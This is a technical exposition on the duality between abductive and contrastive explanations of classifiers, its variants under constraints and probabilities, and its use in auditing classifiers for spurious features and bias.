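A classifier may have more than two classes, and a rejected applicant usually wants one particular outcome. A *targeted* CXp is a minimal set of features that, when freed, allows the prediction to change to a chosen class. It is as easy to compute as an ordinary CXp, because the procedure for finding one minimal diagnosis still works when the solver has to produce the chosen class, but the 2020 theorem does not cover targeted CXps.

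To see why, suppose that the wolf classifier also sorts non-wolves into cats if they have fur and lizards if they don't. The original instance, with a snout, fur and snow, is still classified as a wolf, and its AXps are still {snow} and {snout, fur}. The only CXp that targets "cat" is {snout, snow}, since the fur has to stay. Its minimal hitting sets are {snout} and {snow}. They include {snout}, which is not an AXp because a picture with only a snout is classified as a lizard, and they omit the AXp {snout, fur}.

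Holding the snout fixed does guarantee that the animal is not a cat. The negation of "some input gets the class cat" is "no input gets the class cat", which is weaker than "every input gets the class wolf". The general result therefore pairs the CXps for a target class with the minimal feature sets that rule out that class. With only two classes, ruling out the other class is the same as guaranteeing the prediction, so the two kinds of CXp coincide.

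One can still recover the AXps from targeted CXps by collecting the targeted CXps for every other class. Any change of class is a change to some particular class, so the minimal sets among all the targeted CXps are the ordinary CXps. In the example, "lizard" contributes {fur, snow}, which completes the list of CXps.

### Explanations without an instance

An earlier duality does not depend on a particular instance. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an *absolute explanation* of a class as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input containing them. A *counterexample* to a class is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other class. Both consist of features with their values, whereas AXps and CXps are sets of features alone, because the instance supplies the values.

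The absolute explanations of "wolf" in the original two-class example are "snout and fur" and "snow". The counterexamples are "no snout and no snow" and "no fur and no snow". Two sets of values *break* each other if they give different values to the same feature, as "snow" and "no fur and no snow" do. By the theorem, every absolute explanation of a class breaks every counterexample to it. If some pair did not break each other, an input could contain both sets of values, and the classifier would have to give it two classes.

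Breaking plays the role that sharing an element plays in a hitting set. To compute the counterexamples from a complete list of absolute explanations, one contradicts at least one value in each and keeps the minimal results that are free of contradictions. The 2019 paper illustrates this with rules that predict whether a customer will wait for a table. The absolute explanations of "will wait" are:

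1. The restaurant has some customers, and the estimated wait is at most an hour.
2. It is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is at most an hour.

A wait of more than an hour contradicts both explanations, so it is a counterexample by itself. The other way to contradict the first explanation is to deny that the restaurant has "some" customers, the middle value between none and full. The second explanation then needs a separate contradiction, either a weekday or a top price. This gives three counterexamples in total.

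An instance's AXps correspond to the absolute explanations of its class whose values the instance contains. CXps, however, do not correspond to counterexamples in this way, because a CXp depends on the rest of the instance staying the same. For the picture with only a snout, {fur} is a CXp, but fur alone is not enough for the class "wolf". The corresponding counterexample to "not wolf" is "snout and fur", which combines the change (fur) with the support (snout) in the conjunctive counterfactual explanation.

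## Which changes of definition keep the duality

The main objection to AXps and CXps is that they depend on every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Marques-Silva gives the example of a classifier with one feature for an animal's order and another for whether it has wings, so its feature space includes winged elephants. If the classifier puts these in a different class from other elephants, an AXp for an ordinary elephant may have to include the wings feature, and that feature alone may form a CXp. AXps can therefore be larger than necessary, and CXps can rest on impossible inputs.

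Researchers have proposed several repairs, and each changes what makes a set of features sufficient for a prediction. The hitting-set duality still holds after such a change only if sufficiency remains monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient.

If the condition holds, the general proof for monotone properties applies, provided that the contrastive sets are still exactly those whose complements are not sufficient. If the condition fails, so does the duality. Suppose A is a minimal sufficient set and some larger set T containing A is not sufficient. The features outside T then form a contrastive set, which contains a minimal contrastive set. That minimal set shares no feature with A, so A does not hit every minimal contrastive set.

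### Leaving out impossible inputs

A *domain constraint* is a rule about which combinations of values can occur. A set of features is then sufficient if every input that satisfies the constraint and has the same values for those features as the original input gets the predicted class. Fixing more features never adds inputs to check, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, and the duality still holds.

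Suppose that in the wolf example, a snout and fur always occur together. Only four of the eight pictures are then possible, and the classifier labels all of them "wolf" except the one with none of the three features. For the picture with all three, fixing any one feature rules out that exception. The AXps are therefore {snout}, {fur} and {snow}, and the only CXp is {snout, fur, snow}. Without the constraint, the CXps were {snout, snow} and {fur, snow}, but their witnesses had fur without a snout or a snout without fur, which the constraint excludes.

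Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, show that existing programs can handle constraints without modification. They treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs and prove that its AXps are the ordinary AXps of a modified classifier, which gives every impossible input the same class as the instance. Giving those inputs the other class produces the least concise explanations. In the wolf example, the only AXp would then be {snout, fur}.

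Because a constraint only removes inputs, every set that was sufficient without it is still sufficient, so each old AXp contains a new one, and each new CXp contains an old one. In an example from Gorji and Rubin, a company shortlists graduates by the courses they took. For one student, the AXp without constraints consists of having taken probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, so with that constraint the AXp no longer needs to include probability.

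The constraints are often unknown, so Yu and colleagues (2023) extract them from data. Marques-Silva reports experiments in which rules learned from training data made AXps smaller and CXps larger, as expected from the argument above. However, if a learned rule excludes an input that later occurs, the AXp's guarantee does not cover that input.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) considers the extreme case in which only the inputs in a dataset count as possible. Testing a set of features then only requires searching the dataset, which is fast and works even if nobody can inspect the classifier. In one example, the classifier predicts 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on or features 3 and 4 are both on. The dataset has six inputs, and feature 2 is on whenever feature 1 is. For the input with every feature on, the AXps within the dataset are {1}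 and {3, 4}, and the CXps are {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The duality holds, but {1} is not an AXp over the full feature space, because an input with only feature 1 on gets class 0.

Explanations based on a dataset can contradict one another. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a mouse is classified as a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle is classified as not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations conflict, but both can hold on a dataset that contains no platypus. AXps that cover all possible inputs cannot conflict in this way.

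### Too many explanations

Constraints shorten AXps but can greatly increase their number. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier uses only the last feature. With 21 features, the constraint is that the last is on exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. If every feature is on, {21} is an AXp, but so is each of the 184,756 sets of 10 other features, because any such set forces feature 21 to be on.

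Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing the *coverage* of explanations, meaning the possible inputs to which each applies. They discard an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. In the example, {21} covers every possible input in which feature 21 is on, so it replaces all the others. This test is harder because the program has to show that no sufficient set has greater coverage, which in general takes more than an ordinary call to a SAT solver.

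The selection also breaks the duality with CXps. The only minimal hitting set of the shortened list is {21}, but freeing feature 21 alone cannot change the prediction, because the other 20 features force feature 21 to be on. Each actual CXp contains feature 21 and 11 of the others. Sufficiency is still monotone here, but the duality requires all the minimal sufficient sets. Enumerating both families before discarding explanations by coverage avoids this problem.

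### Staying close to the instance

Another restriction is to consider only inputs within a chosen distance of the instance. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that the duality holds for any such distance. It holds because the permitted inputs depend on the instance but, as with domain constraints, not on which features the program is testing.

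The classifier in their example has three numerical features and predicts class 1 if x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3. In the instance, every feature equals 1. If distance is the sum of the changes to the three features, the explanations are as follows.

| Largest distance allowed | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | the empty set | none |
| above 0.5, up to 2 | {x1} | {x1} |
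| above 2 | {x1, x2, x3} | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |

In the first row, no permitted input changes the class, so no feature has to stay fixed. In the second, a change to x1 can alter the class, but changes to x2 and x3 alone are too small to do so. In the third, changing any one feature can alter the class. Programs that search for adversarial examples can run these tests if they can keep chosen features fixed.

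Huang and Marques-Silva also state that the number of AXps never falls as the distance grows, but one of their examples contradicts this. The example has two features. At the smaller distance, the class changes only if both features change, so the AXps are {1} and {2}. At the larger distance, changing either feature alone can change the class, so the only AXp is {1, 2}.

Marques-Silva suggests measuring distance by the number of features changed. With a limit of k features, the CXps are the ordinary CXps with at most k features, because a witness for a CXp alters every feature in it. If a search stops after level k of an HS-tree, fixing the features in any minimal hitting set of the CXps it has found guarantees the prediction for every input that differs from the instance in at most k features. That hitting set may not be an AXp for the full feature space. For the picture with a snout, fur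 and snow, without the domain constraint, every CXp has two features. With k = 1 there are no CXps, and the empty set is sufficient, since changing one feature never changes the class.

### Ranges instead of single values

AXps can also be too narrow. An explanation that applies only to patients exactly 1.825 metres tall is less useful than one that covers everyone between 1.75 and 1.84 metres. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an AXp and widen each value to a set of values, as far as they can while the prediction remains guaranteed.

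In their example, a classifier computes a student's score as the larger of the optional project mark and the weighted sum 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project gets a B. One AXp consists of the quiz and project marks. The algorithm widens these in steps of 0.2 and finds that a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantee a B, whatever the exam and homework marks are.

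Widening the values does not change which features belong to an AXp, so the families of AXps and CXps stay the same and the duality holds. Inflation cannot widen a feature in an AXp to all its possible values, because the feature would then be unnecessary. Inflation therefore cannot widen a yes-or-no feature at all, so it adds nothing to the wolf example.

Izza and colleagues also extend the duality to feature values. They give each feature in a CXp a set of new values, including one that can change the class. For every AXp and CXp, at least one feature's new values must then have no overlap with the values the AXp permits, just as every absolute explanation must break every counterexample. For example, one of their classifiers predicts an accident risk when the driver is young or senior, rather than adult, and the car is red, blue, green or black. For a young driver with a red car, the inflated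 AXp permits both of those ages and all four colours. One CXp changes the age to "adult", and the other changes the colour to silver or white.

The procedure was practical for random forests of 100 trees. On 38 datasets, the average time per dataset ranged from 0.02 to 144.48 seconds, with an overall mean of 7.11 seconds.

### Sufficiency with high probability

The repairs so far keep an absolute guarantee, which may require more features than a person can take in. A *probabilistic explanation* allows some exceptions. If v is the instance and c its class, a set X is sufficient at threshold d if

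Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ≥ d.

Marques-Silva illustrates the reduction in explanation size with a decision tree that has five binary features. The instance's AXp has two features, but fixing one of them preserves the class for 14 of the 16 inputs that share its value, a proportion of 0.875. That feature alone is therefore sufficient at a threshold of 0.85.

At thresholds below 1, this definition can violate monotonicity. Take a classifier with two binary features that predicts class 1 if x1 = 0 or x2 = 1. Let the instance be (1, 1), all inputs be equally likely, and d be 0.7.

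| Features held | Inputs that remain | Share in class 1 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 3/4 | yes |
| x1 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1/2 | no |
| x2 | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | yes |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1) | 1 | yes |

The empty set is sufficient, but adding x1 makes it insufficient. Holding x1 at 1 removes two inputs in class 1 and keeps the only one in class 0, so the share in class 1 falls. The duality also fails. The only insufficient set is {x1}, so the only contrastive set is its complement, {x2}. The minimal hitting set is therefore {x2}, but the minimal sufficient set is empty.

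A definition that uses probabilities can keep the duality. With d = 1, a set is sufficient if every input that shares its values and has a positive probability gets the predicted class. This is the same as a domain constraint that excludes inputs with probability zero, so the duality holds.

### Replacing features with a baseline

Many explanation methods remove a feature by replacing its value with a fixed *baseline*, such as zero, an average or a grey patch in an image. A set of features is then sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all the other features take their baseline values. Checking this takes one run of the classifier, whereas an AXp test has to cover every value the other features could take.

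This definition can also violate monotonicity. Suppose the classifier is an exclusive-OR of two features, so it outputs 1 when they differ. The instance is (1, 1), which gets class 0, and the baseline is 0.

- With both features held, the input is (1, 1) and the class stays 0.
- With only x1 held, the input is (1, 0) and the class becomes 1.
- With only x2 held, the input is (0, 1) and the class becomes 1.
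- With neither held, the input is (0, 0) and the class is 0 again.

The empty set and the full set are sufficient, but the two one-element sets are not, so sufficiency is not monotone.

For *monotonic* classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the predicted class, testing two baselines gives the same answer as testing the full feature space, so the duality still holds. Marques-Silva describes an algorithm that tests a set of features by giving all the others first their lowest values and then their highest. If both inputs get the predicted class, so does every input in between. For example, a student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and no project gets an A, which requires a score of at least 9. Keeping the quiz and exam marks and setting the other two to 0 gives a score of 9, and setting the other two to 10 gives a score of 10. Both earn an A, so the quiz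 and exam marks are sufficient.

One baseline may not be enough even for such a classifier. If the baseline for every feature is "absent", removing features from the picture with a snout but no fur or snow never turns it into a wolf. Every set is then sufficient, including the empty set. Sufficiency is monotone and the duality holds, but the result is useless because the test never adds fur or snow.

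### What an enumerator returns when the condition fails

Deletion tests each feature only once, which is justified only if sufficiency is monotone. In the probabilistic example, the result depends on the order of the tests. If deletion tests x1 first, it removes x1, then x2, and returns the empty set. If it tests x2 first, it keeps x2 because {x1} is not sufficient. It then removes x1 and returns {x2}, even though the empty set is also sufficient.

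The joint loop inherits these errors. In the first order, it reports the empty set as an AXp and stops, because no set can hit the empty set, so it never finds the contrastive set {x2}. In the second order, it reports {x2} as both an AXp and a CXp, and misses the empty set.

In the exclusive-OR example, the loop returns the AXp {x1, x2} and the CXps {x1} and {x2}, whatever the deletion order. These are the correct explanations over the full feature space, but {x1, x2} is not minimal under the baseline definition, since the empty set is sufficient. The loop misses this because it tries removing one feature at a time, and the original prediction returns only when both are removed.

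In all three runs, the reported AXps and CXps are the minimal hitting sets of each other, so a match between the two lists does not show that the definition is monotone. A better check is to add features to sufficient sets and test whether they are still sufficient. One failure proves that the definition is not monotone, although any number of successes leaves the question open.

### Alternatives that keep the guarantee

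One way to restore monotonicity is to count a set as sufficient only if it and all its supersets reach the threshold. In the probabilistic example, this excludes the empty set, because its superset {x1} falls short, and leaves {x2} as the only minimal sufficient set. However, testing a single set may require checking exponentially many supersets.

An easier option is to limit the probability that an input both shares the held values and gets a different class. Holding more features cannot raise this probability, so the duality holds. However, the limit is a weak test for large sets. If all features are binary and all inputs equally likely, only 1 in 128 inputs shares any given values of seven features. With a limit of 1%, every set of seven features would therefore pass, even if most inputs with those values got a different class.

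Other methods look for small probabilistic explanations without using the duality. For a decision tree, a program can calculate the exact probability by counting the inputs that follow each path. Marques-Silva reports that methods based on these counts work well in practice, though the sets they return may be only approximately minimal. For classifiers in general, he expects the problem to be beyond current solvers because it combines searching over sets of features with counting inputs.

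The conjunctive counterfactual explanations described earlier do not use probabilities. Their sets of features to change are the CXps, so the duality still holds. The number of features left free measures how broad each guarantee is.

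## Testing a classifier for reliance on spurious features

A feature is spurious if it predicts the class in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A classifier may or may not rely on such a feature, and an auditor can use AXps and CXps to determine whether it does so on any given instance. Let S be the set of features that the auditor suspects, which might contain one feature, such as snow in the background, or many, such as all the pixels along the edge of an image.

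### Four questions about a prediction

| Question | Equivalent condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing only S alter the prediction? | S shares a feature with every AXp | hold the features outside S; is a different class possible? |
| Does S alone fix the prediction? | S shares a feature with every CXp | hold S; is every different class impossible? |
| Is feature i in every AXp? | {i} is a CXp | hold every feature except i; is a different class possible? |
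| Is feature i in some AXp? | i is in some CXp | search over sets of features |

S is a weak CXp if changing only S can alter the prediction, and a weak AXp if S alone determines the prediction. The equivalent conditions in the table follow from the duality. Each test takes one oracle call, however many AXps and CXps there are, and the auditor doesn't have to list them.

Feature i is in every AXp exactly when changing i alone can alter the prediction, so checking this also takes one call. If it can, {i} is a CXp and not just a weak one, because the only smaller set is the empty set, and changing nothing leaves the prediction the same.

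To show that feature i is in some AXp, the auditor has to find a set X that contains i and fixes the prediction, but no longer fixes it once i is free to vary. Every AXp inside X must then contain i. Two calls are enough to check a given X, but with n features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets that contain i, and the auditor has to rule out all of them to show that i is in no AXp. Marques-Silva treats this as a separate query, and in the worst case it is harder than a consistency check. The auditor can instead search for a CXp that contains i, because a feature is in some AXp exactly when it is in some CXp.

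Often no search is necessary. If changing feature i alone can alter the prediction, i is in every AXp, and at least one AXp always exists. If fixing i alone guarantees the prediction, {i} is itself an AXp, unless the classifier gives every input the same class. A search is needed only when the calls that check these two conditions both return "no".

Both properties of S are monotone, so an auditor with a long list of suspect features can start by testing them all together. If the full list lacks one of the properties, every subset lacks it too.

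### Snow in the wolf classifier

The wolf classifier predicts "wolf" if a picture shows both a snout and fur, or if it shows snow. When S is {snow}, the eight possible pictures fall into four groups.

| Picture | Class | Can changing snow alter it? | Does snow alone fix it? | Is snow in some AXp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snout, fur and snow | wolf | no | yes | yes |
| snow, but not both snout and fur | wolf | yes | yes | yes |
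| snout and fur, no snow | wolf | no | no | no |
| no snow, and not both snout and fur | not wolf | yes | no | yes |

For the picture with all three features, removing the snow doesn't change the classification, because the snout and fur are enough for "wolf". An auditor who tests by removing one feature at a time would conclude that the classifier ignores snow. Keeping the snow and varying the other features shows that the classifier does rely on it, because every picture with snow is classified as a wolf, even one with no animal in it.

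The sufficiency test can also miss reliance on a spurious feature. For the picture with only a snout, {snow} is a CXp but not an AXp, so the test returns "no" even though adding snow would change the class.

A feature can be relevant even when both answers are negative, so this case needs a search. In the picture with all three features, changing only the snout doesn't change the prediction and holding only the snout fixed doesn't guarantee it, yet the snout belongs to the AXp {snout, fur}.

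### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

In a fairness audit, S consists of *protected* features, such as gender or ethnicity, which should play no part in the decision. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision *biased* if changing only protected features could change it. They prove (Theorem 4) that a decision is biased exactly when each of its AXps contains a protected feature.

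One of their examples is a college that admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected. Bob is male, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but did not pass the exam. The AXps for his admission are {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown}. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. But the protected features differ, so he would still be admitted if only his gender or only his hometown changed. An auditor has to change both at once to expose the bias.

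A *classifier* is biased if at least one of its possible decisions is. Theorem 5 states that a classifier is biased exactly when some AXp for some decision contains a protected feature, so even an unbiased decision can reveal a biased classifier. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her AXps are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. The first contains no protected feature, so her admission is unbiased. The second contains hometown, which is protected, so the classifier must be biased in its decision on some other applicant. For example, Nancy and Heather are women with good grades who did not pass the exam, and the college admits only Heather, who comes from a rich hometown.

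The proof shows how to construct two inputs that differ only in protected features but get different classes. Suppose an AXp contains some protected features P. Because the AXp is minimal, its other features do not guarantee the prediction, so some input shares the instance's values for those features but gets a different class. If we change this input's values for P to the instance's values, it matches the whole AXp, so the changed input gets the instance's class.

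Examining a single decision can still miss the bias. In a second admissions example from the same paper, hometown is the only protected feature, and two successful applicants, Robin and April, differ only in that Robin comes from a rich hometown. Three of Robin's five AXps contain hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased, but neither of April's two AXps does.

Darwiche and Hirth also test decisions for bias without listing the AXps, since there can be exponentially many. They combine all the AXps into one formula, the *complete reason*. Lisa's is "(grades and exam) or (grades and hometown)". Replacing the unprotected conditions with "true" gives "true or hometown", which always holds, so her decision is unbiased. For Bob, the same replacement gives "male or rich hometown", which can be false, so his decision is biased. If the classifier has already been compiled into a suitable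 logical circuit, building the formula and testing it both take time proportional to the circuit's size. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) recommends using the complete reason rather than listing AXps to test for bias. A single oracle call answers the same question about one decision, so compiling is most useful for auditing many decisions.

Putting the definition of a biased decision into that of a biased classifier gives a test that needs no instance at all:

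∃x, y ∈ F: (xᵢ = yᵢ for every i outside S) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(y).

The solver receives two copies of the classifier. The copies share the features outside S, have separate values for the features in S, and must give different classes. If the constraints are inconsistent, the class never depends on S, and no AXp or CXp for any instance contains a feature in S. If the constraints are consistent, the solution is a pair of instances such as Nancy and Heather. For the wolf classifier, the pair could be the same empty landscape with and without snow.

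This still takes one oracle call, although the formula is about twice as large. A positive answer shows only that at least one such pair exists, and that pair may be very unusual. If the feature space contains impossible inputs, the auditor should add the domain constraints discussed earlier to both copies.

### From single predictions to a dataset

An auditor can run the tests on every instance in a dataset and count the positive answers to find out how often the reliance matters. Suppose the wolf classifier gets 50 pictures of wolves in snow with snout and fur visible, 10 pictures of birds in snow, which have neither, and 40 pictures of lizards on sand, which have only a snout. Adding or removing snow can change the prediction for 50 of the 100 pictures (the birds and lizards). Snow alone fixes the prediction for 60 (the wolves and birds).

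These totals hide the result for wolves, where changing the snow never alters the prediction but snow alone is always enough to determine it. It is therefore better to report both rates separately for each predicted class, and for each kind of input if the auditor has labels for those kinds.

The result of the sufficiency test depends only on the values of S and the predicted class, so one call covers all instances that share them. For snow, one call establishes that every snowy picture gets the class "wolf". Pictures without snow need no call if the dataset already contains two of them that get different classes. The test of whether changing S can alter a prediction may take a call for each instance, because its result also depends on the other features.

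An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular feature can look for candidates by counting the instances in which each feature is a CXp by itself. Finding every single-feature CXp for an instance takes one call per feature. If the count also includes larger CXps, it is safer to count each feature at most once per instance, because an instance with thousands of CXps would otherwise dominate the totals.

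A sample with no positive answers does not prove that the classifier never relies on spurious features. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs gives a positive answer, the true rate in the population they came from is probably below 0.3%, by the usual 95% confidence bound. The bound applies only to that population. The test with two copies of the classifier covers every input, but it does not measure how often positive answers occur.

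### Real and fake digits

In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues used CXps to examine a classifier that separates real handwritten digits from fake ones. The real images came from the standard MNIST collection, and a neural network generated the fakes. The classifier consisted of 100 boosted trees of depth 6 and was 85% accurate on the training images and 80% accurate on the test images. Each of the 784 pixels was a feature with 16 possible shades.

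They first looked at two common measures of importance. The trees' own ranking of pixels is the same for every image, and its top pixels formed a blob that covered much of the picture. SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution to a single prediction, produced a more focused map, but the highlighted pixels were still scattered over the image. Both methods marked some pixels at the edge and some in the middle, but neither showed why those pixels mattered.

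The researchers then enumerated CXps from the smallest upwards and drew a heatmap for each size. In the images they discuss, many of the important edge pixels were CXps by themselves, so changing one of them was enough to change the prediction. Many of the middle pixels appeared in CXps of size two, so they could change the prediction only in pairs. The generating network often left a few grey pixels at the edge of its images, which real digits rarely have, and the researchers concluded from the importance of the edge pixels that the classifier relied on this defect.

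The classifier's dependence on these pixels is certain for each image tested, provided that the logical encoding matches the classifier. The claim that it detects fakes by their grey edges is a further inference from the pixels' positions and the researchers' inspection of the fake images. The paper reports no test in which they removed the grey pixels from the fakes or retrained the classifier without them, so it does not establish how much of the 80% accuracy came from the defect. The solver's witnesses could provide some evidence by showing whether turning an edge pixel grey makes the classifier label a real digit as fake.

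Ignatiev and colleagues also compared CXps with SHAP on 100 random images. For each image, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest CXps, about 60 pixels on average, and compared them with the same number of top SHAP pixels. The overlap was 40%. Two random selections of 60 pixels out of 784 would overlap by about 8%, so the two methods clearly agree more than chance would predict. The meaning of the other 60% is less clear, because neither list can serve as ground truth for the other.

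SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature that appears in no AXp above one that does. In one of its examples with four binary features, the AXps for the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Feature 3 has a Shapley value of 0.083 although it is in neither AXp, and feature 4 has a value of exactly 0 although it is in the second. An auditor who dropped every feature with a score of 0 would therefore lose feature 4, which can help determine the prediction.

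In a second experiment, a classifier that distinguished the digit 3 from the digit 5 was 97% accurate on test images, and the overlap with SHAP was 60%. Many single-pixel CXps for the 5 shown in the paper lay in a belt across the upper middle of the image, where the two digits do differ. As with the fake digits, the procedure found pixels that could each change the class alone. Judging these pixels legitimate and the grey edges spurious requires knowing what a 3 and a 5 look like.

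### Three objections

A classifier may pass every test on S and still use the same information through a *proxy*, a feature outside S that is correlated with those in S. Suppose the wolf classifier relied on a bright background instead of snow. Snow would then appear in no AXp, and changing only the snow feature would never change the class. The classifier would still label birds in snow as wolves, because snow is bright.

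The simplest reply is to add the proxy to S. Darwiche and Hirth's examples of protected features include both ethnicity and zip code, which can stand in for it. This works only for proxies that the auditor has thought of. If the connection is a strict rule, a domain constraint can also help. Under the constraint that snow is always bright, holding the snow fixed guarantees a bright background and therefore the prediction "wolf", so snow alone is now sufficient. Changing only the snow still cannot alter the prediction. Theorem 5 also fails under such constraints, because snow is in an AXp but no two possible pictures that differ only in snow get different classes. If the connection has exceptions, such as snow at dusk, the constraint is false and the sufficiency test on snow fails again. Finding a proxy of that kind is a statistical problem.

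Another objection is that the result depends mostly on the auditor's judgement, since the solver finds dependence and a person decides whether it is spurious. For some features, this is hard to decide. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses images of ovarian follicles labelled by stage of growth. The stage should be judged by the number of cell layers. Size is not a valid criterion, but it is a sensible clue, because 83% of the early-stage follicles are small and 80% of the later-stage ones are large.

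The tests keep this judgement separate from the question of whether the classifier depends on a feature, though auditors still have to make it. Two auditors who disagree about whether using size is a fault can run the same tests, with and without size in S, and agree on the results. Accuracy can then help them decide. Delzer and Bender's follicle classifier was right for 84.5% of the test images overall, but when they divided the images by stage and size, it was right for only 48.1% of the worst group. That is a practical reason to treat its use of size as a fault.

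The remaining objection is that it hardly matters that snow alone is enough for the prediction if every snowy picture the classifier will ever receive also shows a snout and fur. This is correct for those pictures. Removing all the snow from them would not change any prediction, so the accuracy would stay the same.

But it assumes that future inputs will resemble the current ones. In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments, a network had to tell a dark square from a bright one, and the brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of the training images. The background was misleading in 4 of the 200 validation images, and validation accuracy was 97.5%. When the background was misleading in half of the test images, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and it was 1.8% in the worst group. An auditor who finds that snow is sufficient should ask whether snow could appear without wolves where the classifier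 will be used.

### Statistical detection

The three quick tests require a suspected spurious feature and an exact encoding of the classifier. Statistical methods instead look for regularities in the data and in the classifier's behaviour, so they can suggest which features to suspect and can be used on larger models. They guarantee nothing about untested inputs. Several 2026 papers show how well these methods work.

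Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automatic procedure for text classifiers. They test it mainly on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
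2. Fisher's exact test selects the patterns that occur with some label more often than chance would explain. The association must appear again in a separate part of the data.
3. A screening test considers texts that contain the pattern but whose correct label is a different one. A pattern passes if the classifier predicts the associated label more often for these texts than it does when the pattern is absent.
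4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. If the probability of the associated label falls significantly on average, the procedure counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses.

The word "never", for example, is associated with contradiction in the training data, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but this association alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. Of ten patterns tested, the procedure confirmed that the language model BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six, although both had learned from the same data. For sentiment classification, it found correlated patterns but none that the classifier used, and correcting for them didn't improve results.

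The last two steps resemble the two tests on S. Editing a text to remove a pattern is a sampled version of changing only S, and it has the same weakness, since the prediction may not change if the text contains another sufficient cue. Ravuru and Srivastava reduce this problem by measuring probabilities instead of classes, and by removing confirmed patterns together when a text contains several. Joint removal would catch a case like Bob's, in which either protected feature is enough, but it makes it harder to attribute the effect to one pattern. The screening step is closer to the sufficiency test. For the wolf classifier, screening would show that the classifier labels snowy pictures without wolves as wolves, as long as the dataset contains enough such pictures.

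For images, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, a method that computes a heatmap of influential regions for each image and clusters similar heatmaps. Each cluster should correspond to one strategy of the classifier, such as looking at the background. They trained networks on five datasets, most of which had 1,000 images and rare groups that made up only 1% of them. SpRAy was consistently accurate only on the dataset of squares, where the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. Only 20% of its labels for one rare group were correct when the feature was the opacity of a watermark, and it produced no usable clusters when the feature was a person's gender in a task about hair colour.

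In some cases it grouped the images by something else, such as a black bar across a few tissue samples or the background colour of portraits. These may have been real shortcuts that the researchers had not planned, but the researchers had no labels to check this. The good results also took a lot of tuning and manual sorting, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have reproduced them.

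A method for audio classifiers did better under controlled conditions. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested it with five planted correlations, four of which the classifiers had learned to use. The method raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut, and it clearly identified three of the four learned correlations. For the fourth, in which the planted sound was wind, it reported a continuous sound. An auditor could use such a vague result as a starting point for choosing S, but would first have to express a sound such as wind as a set of features.

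Some statistical tests examine the benchmark instead of the classifier under audit. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of fake and genuine news with lightweight probes, such as a classifier that sees only each article's metadata. The paper argues that if such a probe succeeds, the benchmark deserves scrutiny rather than the model. A high score on that benchmark is then poor evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise fake news, but auditors still have to test a particular classifier to find out whether it uses the metadata.

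## When enumeration becomes infeasible and what partial lists show

An auditor who already suspects certain features can test them with a few solver calls. Listing every AXp and CXp is much more work, and it can fail for several independent reasons. There may be too many sets, converting one family into the other may take too long, or each oracle call may be too slow.

### Too many sets

Suppose a classifier has 60 yes-or-no features in 30 pairs, and predicts class 1 if every pair has at least one feature that is on:

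(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and … and (x59 or x60).

In the instance, every feature is on. Changing the class requires switching off both features of some pair, so the CXps are the 30 pairs. Guaranteeing the class requires fixing one feature from each pair, and with two choices per pair, there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 AXps. A program that produced 1,000 of them a second would need about 12 days. If we swap "and" and "or" in the classifier, the AXps become the CXps and vice versa, so there are 30 AXps and over a billion CXps.

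For many purposes, the short list of 30 pairs makes the long list of AXps unnecessary here. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it hits every pair, which is easy to check.

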